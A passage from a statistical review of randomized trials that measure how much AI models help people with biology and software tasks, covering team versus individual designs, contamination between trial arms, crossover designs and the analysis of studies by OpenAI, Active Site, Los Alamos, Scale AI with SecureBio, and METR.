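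People working alone with AI did at least as well on average as pairs without it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues concluded that AI can replace some of what a teammate provides. One sign was that commercial staff working alone without AI tended to propose commercial ideas and researchers technical ones, but with AI the two groups' ideas looked much alike.

AI added 0.37 standard deviations to the work of individuals but only 0.15 to the work of pairs, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that roughly 60% of the benefit to individuals came from AI doing things that a teammate would otherwise have done. They call this estimate indicative, but even that overstates the evidence, because the two uplifts differ by about 0.22 and a rough calculation from the published figures gives a margin of error of about 0.32 either way. The uplift may be smaller for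 pairs, but the experiment does not rule out equal uplifts.

The results by experience fit the idea that an expert member already supplies what AI would. AI added about 0.09 standard deviations in pairs where at least one member developed new products as a core part of their job, and about 0.31 in pairs where both members did so only occasionally. These subgroups are small, though, and the difference could easily be chance.

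Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce a top-10% solution, doing so 15% of the time, compared with 5.8% for people working alone without AI. Neither their lead over individuals with AI (p = 0.06) nor their lead over pairs without AI (p = 0.19) was statistically significant. Someone who cares mainly about rare excellent results, such as an analyst of catastrophic risk, could therefore reach a different conclusion about teams than someone who looks at averages.

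The experiment compared pairs with single people and had no nominal pairs, so it can't show that talking to each other helped. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two solutions written separately would on average score 0.56 standard deviations above a typical one, more than double the 0.24 that real pairs gained. That assumes somebody can tell which of the two is better, and participants were not especially good at this. Pairs without AI picked the best of their own five ideas about half the time, and people with AI, alone or in pairs, about 37% of the time. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the assistant's responses may have been too approving, or that people thought less hard about ideas they had not come up with.

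Some features of the design also complicate the comparison. The people with AI received an extra hour of training in how to use it. When one member of a pair did not turn up, the organizers moved the other to working alone, so team assignment was not entirely random. Four authors worked at Procter & Gamble. The control condition was work without generative AI, which the paper does not define as internet-only.

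### Replacing a teammate in other studies

No later study appears to have repeated the full Procter & Gamble design, but several bear on its conclusion that AI can stand in for a colleague. Li and colleagues had 139 people do their two tasks alone with ChatGPT. Their work averaged 5.22 for quality, compared with 5.59 for teams without AI. They also spent much less time on it, and the quality gap was no longer significant after adjusting for time. The paper bases its claim that one person with AI can match a conventional team on this adjusted result. This is weaker evidence than the Procter & Gamble result because the individuals took part in a separate experiment, so people were not randomly assigned to work alone or in a team. Nobody worked alone without AI, so the study can't measure AI's uplift for individuals.

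Ju and Aral compared pairs of people designing advertisements with pairs made up of one person and an AI. According to the review *AI and jobs* (2025), the mixed pairs made 60% to 73% more advertisements and sent 23% fewer social messages. Working with an AI may be faster partly because less time goes to conversation, though output is only part of what a teammate contributes.

*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) analyzes 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new digital products. After ChatGPT came out, launches by individuals grew much faster than launches by teams, but teams' share of the highest-ranked products increased. This resembles the top-10% result at Procter & Gamble, but founders choose whether to work alone, and many of the new solo products were quick experiments that were never updated.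 Teams' larger share of the top products may therefore reflect who launches products alone as much as what AI does for teams.

### From product ideas to biology

The closest biology tasks to the Procter & Gamble workshop are written plans like those in the RAND and Meta trials, which experts also scored. The match is still poor on feasibility, the quality that matters most and the one RAND's experts scored. At Procter & Gamble, AI raised the judges' scores for novelty and business potential but made no significant difference to feasibility. If AI mostly makes ideas more original, a trial that scores plans on whether they would work may find little uplift for individuals or teams.

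In laboratory work, several steps usually have to succeed in sequence, so one badly done step can ruin an otherwise excellent project. When people divide those steps between them, the weakest member's skill is a better guide to the team's result than the average skill. Some of the skill is also manual, and a teammate can demonstrate a technique in a way that a chatbot can't. However, a laboratory team can tell from a failed experiment that something is wrong, while a product team may never find out that its idea was bad.

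The participants also differ. Procter & Gamble's were professionals working in their own field, and most pairs included someone experienced in the task. Novices in biology start with much lower chances of success, closer to those in the right-hand column of the first table. At those chances, a team that needs only one right answer gains more from AI than an individual does. Time matters too. RAND's cells had seven weeks to pool what they knew, while the Procter & Gamble pairs, who mostly did not know each other, had one day.

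For these reasons, the Procter & Gamble gains of 0.37 for individuals and 0.15 for pairs are not usable estimates for biology, where pairs might even gain more than individuals. A biology trial could test this by assigning both individuals and teams to AI or to search, but none appears to have done so. Without running a new trial, researchers could start with existing trials of individuals, drawing random sets of three people from each arm, keeping the best plan in each set and comparing the arms again. That would estimate the uplift for nominal teams, but not how much real teammates would gain or lose by talking to one another.

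## Individuals as the unit

In the same month that RAND published its comparison of 12 plans, OpenAI published a trial that scored 100 people individually. Assigning individuals yields more observations than assigning teams, but the usual analysis assumes that no participant's score depends on another's condition. That assumption is plausible when participants take a single three-hour test, but less so when they spend eight weeks in the same laboratory.

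### OpenAI's experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biology experts, who had PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each cohort, OpenAI randomly assigned half the participants to use GPT-4 as well as the internet and half to use the internet alone. This prevented chance from putting most of the experts in one arm. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

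Each person worked on five written research tasks, one for each of five stages in creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. The typical participant needed about three hours, and only two of the 100 ran out of time. The tasks came in random order, so any improvement during the session would not consistently favor one task. An outside expert scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model, and a second expert checked the scores.

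Compared with peers who didn't have GPT-4, experts with it averaged 0.88 points more for accuracy and students with it averaged 0.25 points more. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI suspected that part of the gain in completeness came from the model's tendency to write long answers, since people who search the web don't always write down everything they find. GPT-4 did not save time for experts or students.

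None of these gains was statistically significant, partly because of how OpenAI tested them. It compared the arms on five measures for each of five tasks in each of two cohorts, which makes 50 comparisons. Even if AI made no difference, 50 tests at the usual 5% level would produce two or three false positives on average. OpenAI therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. It does not report how many tests it corrected for. If it was 50, each p-value had to be below 0.1%, which with 25 people in each arm takes an observed difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. An uncorrected test would need about half that.

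In a footnote, OpenAI adds that a single test of total accuracy, which would need no correction, would have been significant. It doesn't say which cohort it means, but it is probably the experts. The students' 0.25-point gain would pass such a test only if the standard deviation of their average scores were about half a point or less on a ten-point scale. The experts' gain would pass with a standard deviation of up to about 1.9 points.

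If OpenAI had named total accuracy as its main outcome beforehand, it could have reported a statistically significant uplift from the same data in January 2024. A result is weaker evidence when the outcome is chosen afterwards, because a researcher who tries enough summaries will usually find a significant one. But the correction also makes real effects easier to miss. OpenAI argued that standard methods are built to avoid false positives, while in tests of dangerous capabilities a missed effect may do much more harm. GPT-4 probably helped the experts somewhat, but the trial could not measure precisely how much.

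The trial is a poor guide to whether experts gain more than students, because it randomized access to the model only within each cohort, and the cohorts differed in more than expertise. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered hazardous questions directly, while the students had the standard version. A simple text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. About half of the students also used language models every day, but very few of the experts did.

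OpenAI listed its use of individuals instead of teams as one possible reason its results looked more positive than RAND's. It also listed its larger sample, different scoring and tasks, shorter duration and use of a research version of the model. Because the trials differed in so many ways, comparing them can't show how much the unit of randomization mattered.

### Active Site's eight weeks in the laboratory

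OpenAI's participants only had to write answers, whereas Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research organization Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether novices could carry out the work. Their trial was the largest of its kind in a physical laboratory when they published the results in February 2026.

The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone, with separate randomization for the morning and afternoon sessions. Everyone took the same four-hour course in using language models before randomization, so the course can't explain a difference between the arms. Participants got objectives for each task but no instructions for reaching them, and could try as often as they liked. The people who assessed their samples did not know which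 arm each one came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The table shows this result and those for the five separate tasks. The p-values are from one-sided tests for a benefit from AI. Two-sided values for the apparent benefits would be roughly twice as large.

| Outcome | AI minus internet only, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval | One-sided p-value |
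|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 | −9.9 to 6.9 | 0.76 |
| Pipetting | +4.2 | −8.6 to 16.9 | 0.33 |
| Cell culture (core) | +13.6 | −1.8 to 28.1 | 0.06 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | −2.8 | −14.9 to 9.2 | 0.75 |
| Production of a harmless virus (core) | +6.3 | −5.2 to 17.8 | 0.19 |
| RNA measurement | +3.8 | −5.6 to 13.4 | 0.29 |

The main result is weak evidence against uplift because almost nobody in either arm succeeded. Two more successes in the AI arm would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a trial of about 150 people would have been large enough to detect that difference. At the rates they saw, they calculated only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

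The researchers chose one main outcome in advance, so they avoided OpenAI's problem of spreading the evidence over many tests. But this made the trial depend on a single outcome, which turned out to be too hard.

The clearest hint of a benefit is in cell culture, where 68.8% of participants in the AI arm succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the internet-only arm. The AI arm also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (p = 0.025). This comparison is less trustworthy than the full one because people decided how often to attend after they knew their condition. However, the two arms lost almost the same number of people, 13 with AI and 12 without, which is reassuring.

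After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, with a term for each person's general skill to account for the five results from each participant. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a moderate drop in the success rate to more than a doubling, although the estimated probability of some benefit was about 85%.

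The AI arm was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the 22 comparisons largely repeat one another. Anyone who reached the fourth step of a task had also passed the first three, and the same 153 people supplied the results for every task. A separate analysis of how far people got in each task estimated the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

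The AI models also changed during the trial. Participants could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers, and they got access to GPT-5 on August 7, about two weeks before the trial ended. Both arms ran over the same dates, so the comparison is still fair, but the result reflects a mixture of mid-2025 models. Models from late 2026 might do considerably better, particularly at cloning, where these models often produced wrong sequences and suggested the wrong materials.

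### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center. The researchers randomly divided ten employees without laboratory experience into two groups of five. One group had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other had only the internet. The task was a three-day procedure that makes bacteria produce a harmless protein, and each person could try twice.

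On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI got through all three days, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, at least three of the four successes would still land in the AI group about 26% of the time. After the second attempt, the totals were four and three, and a chemical test confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without. (The text mentions only one extra success in the internet-only group on the second attempt, but the results for each participant show two.)

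Romero-Severson and colleagues isolated the participants as far as they could to keep them from copying each other. According to the abstract, the researchers recorded how participants interacted with the AI, the internet, the equipment and one another, but the paper contains no observations of participants interacting with one another, and their isolation left little to observe. The trial is therefore an example of how to prevent participants from influencing one another and offers no evidence of how much they would do so if left together.

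Experts also helped participants who got stuck, for example by helping to write another prompt. Both groups could get this help, which may have narrowed the gap between them by letting some people in the internet-only group succeed who would otherwise have failed. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that their control group's success should not be taken at face value for this reason. An expert who has watched several people struggle may also give better help to the next one, so even isolated participants may affect each other indirectly. The paper doesn't discuss that possibility.

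Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis testing makes little sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. Those differences do make a comparison of five people with five hard to trust, but they are also why trials randomize more people. A stronger argument in the paper is that direct observation can reveal where people go wrong, which a count of passes and failures would miss. While preparing the trial, for instance, the researchers saw volunteers get confused by instructions from an earlier version of ChatGPT to press a red button on equipment that had none.

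### Expert tests by AI developers

More recent evidence about experts comes mostly from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists two trials, but the developers' cards from September give little information about randomized comparisons.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists uplift trials among its methods, but its section on biological and chemical tests with people reports expert ratings, a planning exercise and an attempt by some of Anthropic's own science fellows to use the model. None of these has an internet-only arm, so there was no assignment to AI or search.

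In that card, "uplift" instead means the score experts gave the model's usefulness after working with it, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Each expert had to imagine what search alone would have achieved. The biology experts gave a median score of 2.

The planning exercise paired each of five PhD biologists with a specialist in using language models and gave the pairs 16 hours to design a defense against a hypothetical crop disease. Two pairs included a plant disease expert and three included a general microbiologist. The pairs with a plant disease expert scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their work from the others', and the best generalist pair beat one of the expert pairs on every measure. This suggests that AI may narrow the gap between generalists and experts, but no pair attempted the task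 without AI, so the exercise can't show how large the gap would otherwise have been. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

Such impressions can mislead. In Active Site's trial, people with AI became less convinced over the weeks that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped, so at most one group's impression was becoming more accurate.

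OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also relies mainly on tests of the model itself. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, after the model passed the warning level on three of four automated tests. Alongside these tests, the card mentions earlier laboratory uplift studies, but that passage doesn't give their sample sizes or explain how participants were assigned. OpenAI says further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

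Caution is reasonable for a developer that must decide on safeguards before a trial could finish. But automated tests leave out the user. The mid-2025 models did well on biology benchmarks but made little difference to how many of Active Site's novices completed the core tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic now have much stronger models, but the September cards do not include a randomized comparison that would show how much those models help experts or novices.

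### When one participant affects another

In the example with 36 people, Dana's lunch with Lee led to interference, meaning that Lee's condition affected Dana's score. Most analyses of individual trials assume that this doesn't happen. Without that assumption, Dana could have a different score for each of the roughly nine billion ways to choose the 18 people who get AI. Statisticians write Dana's score as Y(z₁, z₂, …, z₃₆), where each z records one person's condition. Assuming no interference reduces this to Y(z), where z is Dana's own condition.

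The analysis has to assume that participants in one arm don't influence those in the other, because it uses the internet-only arm to represent a world in which nobody has AI. Random assignment doesn't stop participants from talking afterwards, and the average results of the two arms don't show whether they did.

Contamination happens whenever the control group receives some of the treatment, whether secondhand or by using a chatbot directly. Suppose AI would raise the score of each person's plan from 50 points to 60. Six of the 18 people in the internet-only arm have lunch with someone who has the model, and each picks up a tip worth 6 points. The internet-only average rises to 52, and the measured uplift falls from 10 points to 8.

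Interference can also make the measured uplift too large. If the people with AI show one another how to get better answers and each gains another 3 points, their average rises to 63 and the measured uplift to 13 points. That figure may be right for a world where many users swap tips, but it overstates how much AI helps a person working alone, which is what the individual design is supposed to measure.

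Shared equipment could have a similar effect without any conversation. If AI helps people start sooner, they may occupy machines that the internet-only arm needs, and making that arm wait would widen the gap between the two. In Active Site's trial, people with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but the arms worked in separate spaces and Hong and colleagues report no shortages.

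OpenAI's trial left few opportunities for interference between participants. The sessions were short, and participants would be disqualified for using any other AI tool. The experts gave up their phones and worked under a supervisor who could see their screens. All participants signed confidentiality agreements and were trained not to discuss the tasks. OpenAI did this mainly to keep dangerous information from spreading, but it also made early participants less likely to tell later ones about the tasks.

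### Keeping Active Site's arms apart

Active Site had a harder job, because its participants came back five days a week for two months. Hong and colleagues put the two arms in separate spaces, so nobody in the internet-only arm could read a chatbot's answer on a neighbor's screen. They also blocked email and messaging, told participants not to study the task topics outside the sessions, and told the internet-only arm not to use AI for help.

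The ban on outside study depended on participants' honesty, unlike the separate spaces and the blocking. They went home every day, presumably to their own phones and computers. Many came from universities in the Boston area, so some may have known people in the other arm. The paper describes no check on conversations outside the laboratory.

In a survey at the end of the study, 65 of the 76 people in the internet-only arm said they had never used an AI tool during it. Two said they had used one once, two said occasionally, and seven gave no answer. Excluding the four who reported using AI did not change any conclusion. Even if all 11 had used AI and gained its full benefit, a true uplift of 20 percentage points would still have appeared as about 17. This calculation assumes that the other 65 told the truth, but they had some reason not to, because the study rules prohibited AI use.

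Leaks between the arms can't explain why the trial found so little effect on its main outcome. Advice leaked from the AI arm would have raised the success rate of the internet-only arm, but it would not have lowered the AI arm's own rate, which was only 5.2%. Even if every success in the internet-only arm had been due to a leak, the benefit of AI without leaks would have been about five percentage points, far below the 21.6 points the researchers had planned for. Leaks could have had a larger effect on the cell culture result. More than half of the internet-only arm succeeded at that task, and if some of them did so because of leaked advice, the true uplift was larger than 13.6 points.

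### Learning at the next bench

Separate spaces prevent contact between the arms, but each participant still shares a space with dozens of people in the same condition. Hong and colleagues write that participants worked independently and without human guidance, but do not say whether people in the same space could watch one another or talk. What follows is therefore an inference about what could have happened, and they report no evidence that it did.

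Watching someone at the next bench who had already succeeded would have been useful. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn practical skills such as keeping cells free of contamination better from a demonstration than from text. The researchers were surprised that so many novices without AI managed cell culture, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Copying other participants could be part of the explanation, as could videos. The surprise is a little puzzling, though, because the trial plan had assumed a 53% success rate in the internet-only arm, close to the 55.3% they found.

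If people did learn from their neighbors, results would be similar among those who shared a space, and the trial would provide less information than 153 independent participants would. The two arms and two daily sessions made four groups, averaging about 38 people each. Suppose one person in the morning AI group found a better way to handle cells, and the method spread and raised that group's success rate by 20 points. The rate for the whole AI arm would rise by about 10 points, which is most of the 13.6-point difference the trial found. The same discovery in an internet-only group could have hidden a real benefit of about 10 points from AI.

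Copying within an arm would make the result less certain than the published intervals suggest, though it would not push the result in a predictable direction. The amount of added uncertainty depends on how closely people in the same group resembled one another. The combined model, which gives the estimate of 1.42, doesn't account for this added uncertainty because, as the paper describes it, the model has terms for persons and tasks but none for the shared space or session.

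The problem may have been modest. Most people in both arms never completed the cloning or virus tasks, although they had weeks to try. If successful participants had freely taught their neighbors, more than nine of 153 people would probably have finished the core tasks. But part of the difficulty in those tasks was choosing the right materials and designs, which is harder to learn by watching than a hand movement is. So copying may have mattered for cell culture and hardly at all for cloning.

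Active Site could use its existing records to check whether skills spread among neighbors. If they did, several people in the same group should have had their first success within a few days of each other. The researchers could also compare the benefit of AI in the morning and afternoon sessions. A very large difference would suggest that something about the groups mattered, although with only two sessions the check would be crude. Participants also chose their own session, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

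If both arms had worked in the same space, their surroundings could not have made their results differ. But the internet-only arm could have watched people follow the AI's advice, which is probably a worse problem. Complete isolation, as at Los Alamos, avoids both problems, but it is hard to provide for 153 people who each need a laboratory bench for eight weeks. A practical compromise would be to use several smaller rooms for each arm, assign people to them at random and record who worked beside whom. The researchers could then measure how much the results varied from room to room and include that variation in the uncertainty of the estimate.

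## Crossover designs: the same person with and without AI

In a trial of individuals, one arm may by chance have more good planners than the other. A crossover design avoids this problem by comparing each person's score with AI to their own score without it. Half of the participants, chosen at random, start with AI, and the other half start with search.

Each person's scores with and without AI come from different days and usually from different tasks. Unless the organizers plan for this, they may mistake the effect of the day or the task for the effect of AI.

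### Random order

People may do better on the second day because they have had practice, or worse because they are tired or bored. A period effect is a change over time that would occur under either condition. Suppose that in the 36-person example, participants would average 50 points on the first day with search alone, AI adds 8 points to a plan's score, and a day's practice adds 6.

| Sequence | People | Day 1 | Day 2 | AI minus search |
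|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, then search | 18 | 58 | 56 | +2 |
| Search, then AI | 18 | 50 | 64 | +14 |

Practice raises the first group's search scores, so AI seems to add only 2 points. It raises the second group's AI scores, so AI seems to add 14. The two average to 8, the true uplift. In general, if the uplift is u and the period effect is p, the two groups show differences of u − p and u + p, which average to u however large p is.

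If all 36 people had started with search, the measured uplift would have been 14 points, and there would have been no way to tell from the data that 8 points were due to AI and 6 to practice. Meta's study of computer hacking has this weakness because all its volunteers started with the internet alone.

The two groups don't have to be the same size. If 24 people start with search and 12 with AI, a plain average of the 36 differences is 10 points, but averaging within each group first and then averaging the two results gives 8 again. Letting participants choose their own order is harder to correct for. If AI enthusiasts choose to start with AI and also improve faster with practice, the period effect differs between the groups and no longer cancels. With random assignment, the groups differ in this way only by chance.

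This arithmetic also assumes that there is no carryover, meaning that the first day's condition does not affect the second day's score.

### Balanced tasks

Nobody can write the same plan from scratch twice, so a crossover needs at least two tasks, and one will probably be easier. If everyone does task A on the first day and task B on the second, the difference in difficulty acts like a period effect and cancels in the same way. It does not cancel if everyone uses AI on task B. If people would score 5 points higher on B than on A even without AI, an uplift of 8 points then looks like 13.

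Organizers can protect against both problems by randomizing the order of the conditions and the order of the tasks, which makes four groups of nine:

| Group | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI on task A | Search on task B |
| 2 | AI on task B | Search on task A |
| 3 | Search on task A | AI on task B |
| 4 | Search on task B | AI on task A |

Balance matters most when the tasks are very different. In *How do Copilot Suggestions Impact Developers' Frustration and Productivity?*, Guglielmi, Arnoudova and colleagues (2025) planned to have at least 32 programmers extend a travel-booking system and a brick-breaking game, one with automatic suggestions from the Copilot assistant and one without. If most people had the suggestions while working on the game, the study would partly measure how hard the game is. Programmers can still ask Copilot for help in the comparison condition, so it isn't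 free of AI.

Researchers can also analyze a crossover one period at a time. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) had students at two universities write code with and without AI. AI users had a lower ratio of two kinds of brain wave during the first task and blinked more during the second. The researchers interpret both as signs of lower mental engagement. An effect found in only one period could be due to chance or carryover, so neither result is strong evidence by itself.

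These examples come from software because no published biology uplift trial appears to have used a randomized two-period crossover.

### Alternating conditions and tossing a coin for each task

When people do many short tasks, researchers can switch each person between conditions more than once. The simplest way is to alternate, so that a person uses search on one task, AI on the next and so on. The first condition may or may not be assigned at random, but it determines all the later ones.

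Alternating between search and AI limits how much slow improvement distorts the comparison. Suppose someone starts with search and steadily gains 10 points over 40 questions. Each AI answer comes one question after a search answer, so practice adds only about a quarter of a point to the measured uplift. Practice could add several points in a two-period trial where everybody started with search.

When participants alternate between working with and without AI, the condition can line up with something else that alternates. A participant who answers one question each morning and one each afternoon might always have AI in the afternoon. Participants can also predict their next condition, and if they have any say over the next question, they may save the hard ones for AI.

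Task-level randomization removes the predictability by randomizing each task rather than the person or the order of conditions. The researchers first fix a task, then randomly decide whether the person may use AI on it. Someone may get AI on five tasks in a row, but which tasks those are doesn't depend on the participant or the date.

### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

The biology study closest to a crossover is by Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at the data company Scale AI or the biosecurity organization SecureBio. It was published in February 2026 and covers eight sets of biology tasks, all done on a computer. Participants in the AI condition could choose among models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

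The ten people who alternated between AI and search (the non-STEM cohort) answered questions from six of the task sets over two months. The 47 people in the STEM (science and engineering) cohort could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them a condition and a longer task, and most did only one task. The table shows average scores out of 1. A dash marks a score that the paper gives only in a chart.

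| Task set | Cohort | Tasks | Search only | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Non-STEM | 60 | 0.051 | 0.277 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Non-STEM | 40 | 0.104 | 0.413 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Non-STEM | 40 | – | 0.253 |
| LAB-Bench | Non-STEM | 28 | – | 0.422 |
| World Class Biology | Non-STEM | 20 | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Non-STEM | 18 | – | 0.278 |
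| ABC-Bench, "Fragment" task | STEM | 1 | 0.167 | 0.778 |
| Long-Form Virology | STEM | 1 | 0.582 | 0.534 |

People with AI did better on all six sets in the non-STEM cohort. In the STEM cohort, they did significantly better on two of the three ABC-Bench coding tasks, and nobody scored on the third. The largest gap was on the "Fragment" task, but only about 15 people attempted each coding task. The two averages on "Fragment" are consistent with seven successes among nine people with AI and one among six without. If those counts are right, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

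AI made no significant difference on Long-Form Virology, which took up to 13 hours. The researchers had given every participant the key published paper, and they suspect this turned a search problem into a reading exercise. They also accidentally left a required part of the task out of the instructions.

Novices with AI scored higher than experts with only the internet on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the novices averaged 0.277 and the experts 0.222. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half, so some of the novices' lead may be due to the extra time.

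### Why 4.16 does not mean "4.16 times more accurate"

According to the paper, novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which means that the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 4.16 times as high with AI as without it.

The estimated accuracy was about 5% with search and just over 17% with AI. This is an increase of about three and a half times, which is smaller than the odds ratio of 4.16. An accuracy of 5% means 5 right answers for every 95 wrong, or odds of about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, or an accuracy of 18%, which agrees with the reported figure after rounding. If accuracy with search is 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy with AI of between 12% and 27%.

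The odds ratio is close to the ratio of accuracies when right answers are rare, but the two differ more as right answers become more common. If novices had scored 30% with search, an odds ratio of 4.16 would have raised their score to 64%, about twice as high. A score 4.16 times as high would be impossible, since it would mean getting 125% of the questions right.

Most of the AI scores in the table are well above 17%, probably because statistical models of this kind usually estimate accuracy for a typical person on a typical question. That estimate is lower than the plain average when most questions are very hard and a few are easy. The scores for each task set are therefore a better guide to how many questions people got right.

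### Ten people, several hundred answers

The paper's task counts imply about 390 answers from the non-STEM cohort, or roughly 39 per person. That is a lot of evidence about these ten people but much less about novices in general. If two of the ten were unusually good at using AI, they would raise the AI scores on dozens of questions.

Most of the ten were in-person staff, and some participants in the study had already tested language models or written prompts for them. They may have got more out of the models than ordinary novices would. The label "non-STEM" is also imprecise, since the cohort included a computer science student, and one participant's notes on a LAB-Bench question mention past laboratory work. Previous laboratory experience is less of a problem here than in a parallel-group trial, because it helps the same person in both conditions.

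The researchers analyzed what people wrote using statistical models with separate terms for each participant and each question, as described in the appendix. If the odds ratio came from a similar model, its interval partly accounts for repeated answers. Ten people are still too few to show reliably how much uplift varies among novices. It would help to see the difference between AI and search for each person. If all ten did better with AI, that alone would be strong evidence of a benefit, since this would happen by chance only about once in a thousand tries.

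The paper's count of participants is also confusing. For example, it reports that 83.1% of participants with AI tried to check the AI's answers. That percentage and the others in the same table fit totals of 77 participants with AI and 68 without, but only 57 people took part. The table probably counts each person once per task set, so the same ten people appear in it repeatedly.

Another weakness is how participants received their questions. They picked task labels from a shared spreadsheet, which listed their starting condition and an instruction to work on whichever task set had the fewest completed answers. That rule kept the sets balanced, but Zhang and colleagues don't explain how much choice people had within a set. Participants knew whether AI was coming next because the conditions alternated. If they could choose their questions, saving the hard ones for AI would have made the uplift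 look too small, and saving the easy ones too large.

Two people answered each question in five of the task sets, but only one person answered each question on Humanity's Last Exam, so its AI and search scores come from entirely different questions. Some participants also found questions from that exam posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting answers to it early. Novices with AI beat the models working alone most clearly on this exam, scoring 0.278 against 0.211 for the best model, but that result needs caution because of these problems.

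Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through the study, and the researchers added it to the AI condition. Only 11% of participants used it, and they found that it had no significant effect on the results. Alternating between AI and search helps here because each person answered questions with search both before and after the release. The AI scores still come from a changing mix of models, as in Active Site's laboratory trial.

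Effort is harder to check. Participants could stop when they felt they had made no progress since the last half-hourly checkpoint, and most of those doing the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for right answers. The researchers thought this pay arrangement gave participants less reason to cheat, but it also gave them less reason to keep working on a hard question using search alone, particularly if they had just seen how quickly a model answers.

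### Two cohorts are not a test of two designs

Comparing the cohorts can't show whether alternation produces different results from a parallel-group design, because the cohorts differed in almost every other way too. The non-STEM cohort answered dozens of short questions for $28 an hour, while the STEM cohort mostly did one long task each for $50 an hour. The STEM cohort had the clearest null result, but this is more likely because participants had the key paper in front of them than because of the design.

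To test properly whether crossover and parallel-group trials give similar uplift, researchers would randomly assign similar people to one design or the other and give both groups the same tasks. They could partly test this with a single randomized crossover by comparing the arms on the first day alone, as in a parallel-group trial, and checking whether the full crossover gives a similar uplift.

### METR's trial of software developers

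The best-known trial to randomize whether AI was allowed on each task comes from software development. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR had 16 programmers complete 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks were real bug fixes and new features that took about two hours each.

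Each developer listed the tasks in advance and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was forbidden, developers could still use search engines, even though these sometimes use AI, so this condition resembles an internet-only arm. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. The result applies to tools from the first half of 2025. Current models have far surpassed those tools, but the method is still useful to learn from.

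The raw averages showed a larger slowdown of 34%. By the developers' own forecasts, the tasks that chance had assigned to AI were slightly harder. The main analysis corrects for this with the equation

log(time) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast time without AI),

where "AI" is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The coefficient b compares tasks that the developer expected to take equally long, and a value of about 0.17 corresponds to taking 19% longer. The forecasts can't introduce bias, because developers made them before they knew the condition.

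METR's main confidence interval treats the 246 tasks as separate observations. That is reasonable for estimating the effect on these 16 developers, because each task was randomized separately. An estimate for developers in general also has to account for which developers happened to be recruited. When Becker and colleagues resampled developers as well as tasks, the interval became somewhat wider. The same justification for counting answers separately doesn't apply to the ten alternating participants in the biology study, because a fixed rule set their conditions.

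METR randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI, but developers chose the order after learning the conditions and sometimes worked on several tasks at once. If they did the tasks without AI while they were fresh and left the others for later, tiredness would have made work with AI look slower. Nobody reported doing this, but METR could not rule it out. The slowdown was similar when up to the first eight tasks each developer did with AI were excluded, so a lack of early practice with the tools probably doesn't explain it.

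People can also abandon tasks once they know whether they can use AI. Developers failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it. Among those who finished everything, the slowdown was 21%, so unfinished tasks don't seem to explain the slowdown.

### Participants who won't work without AI

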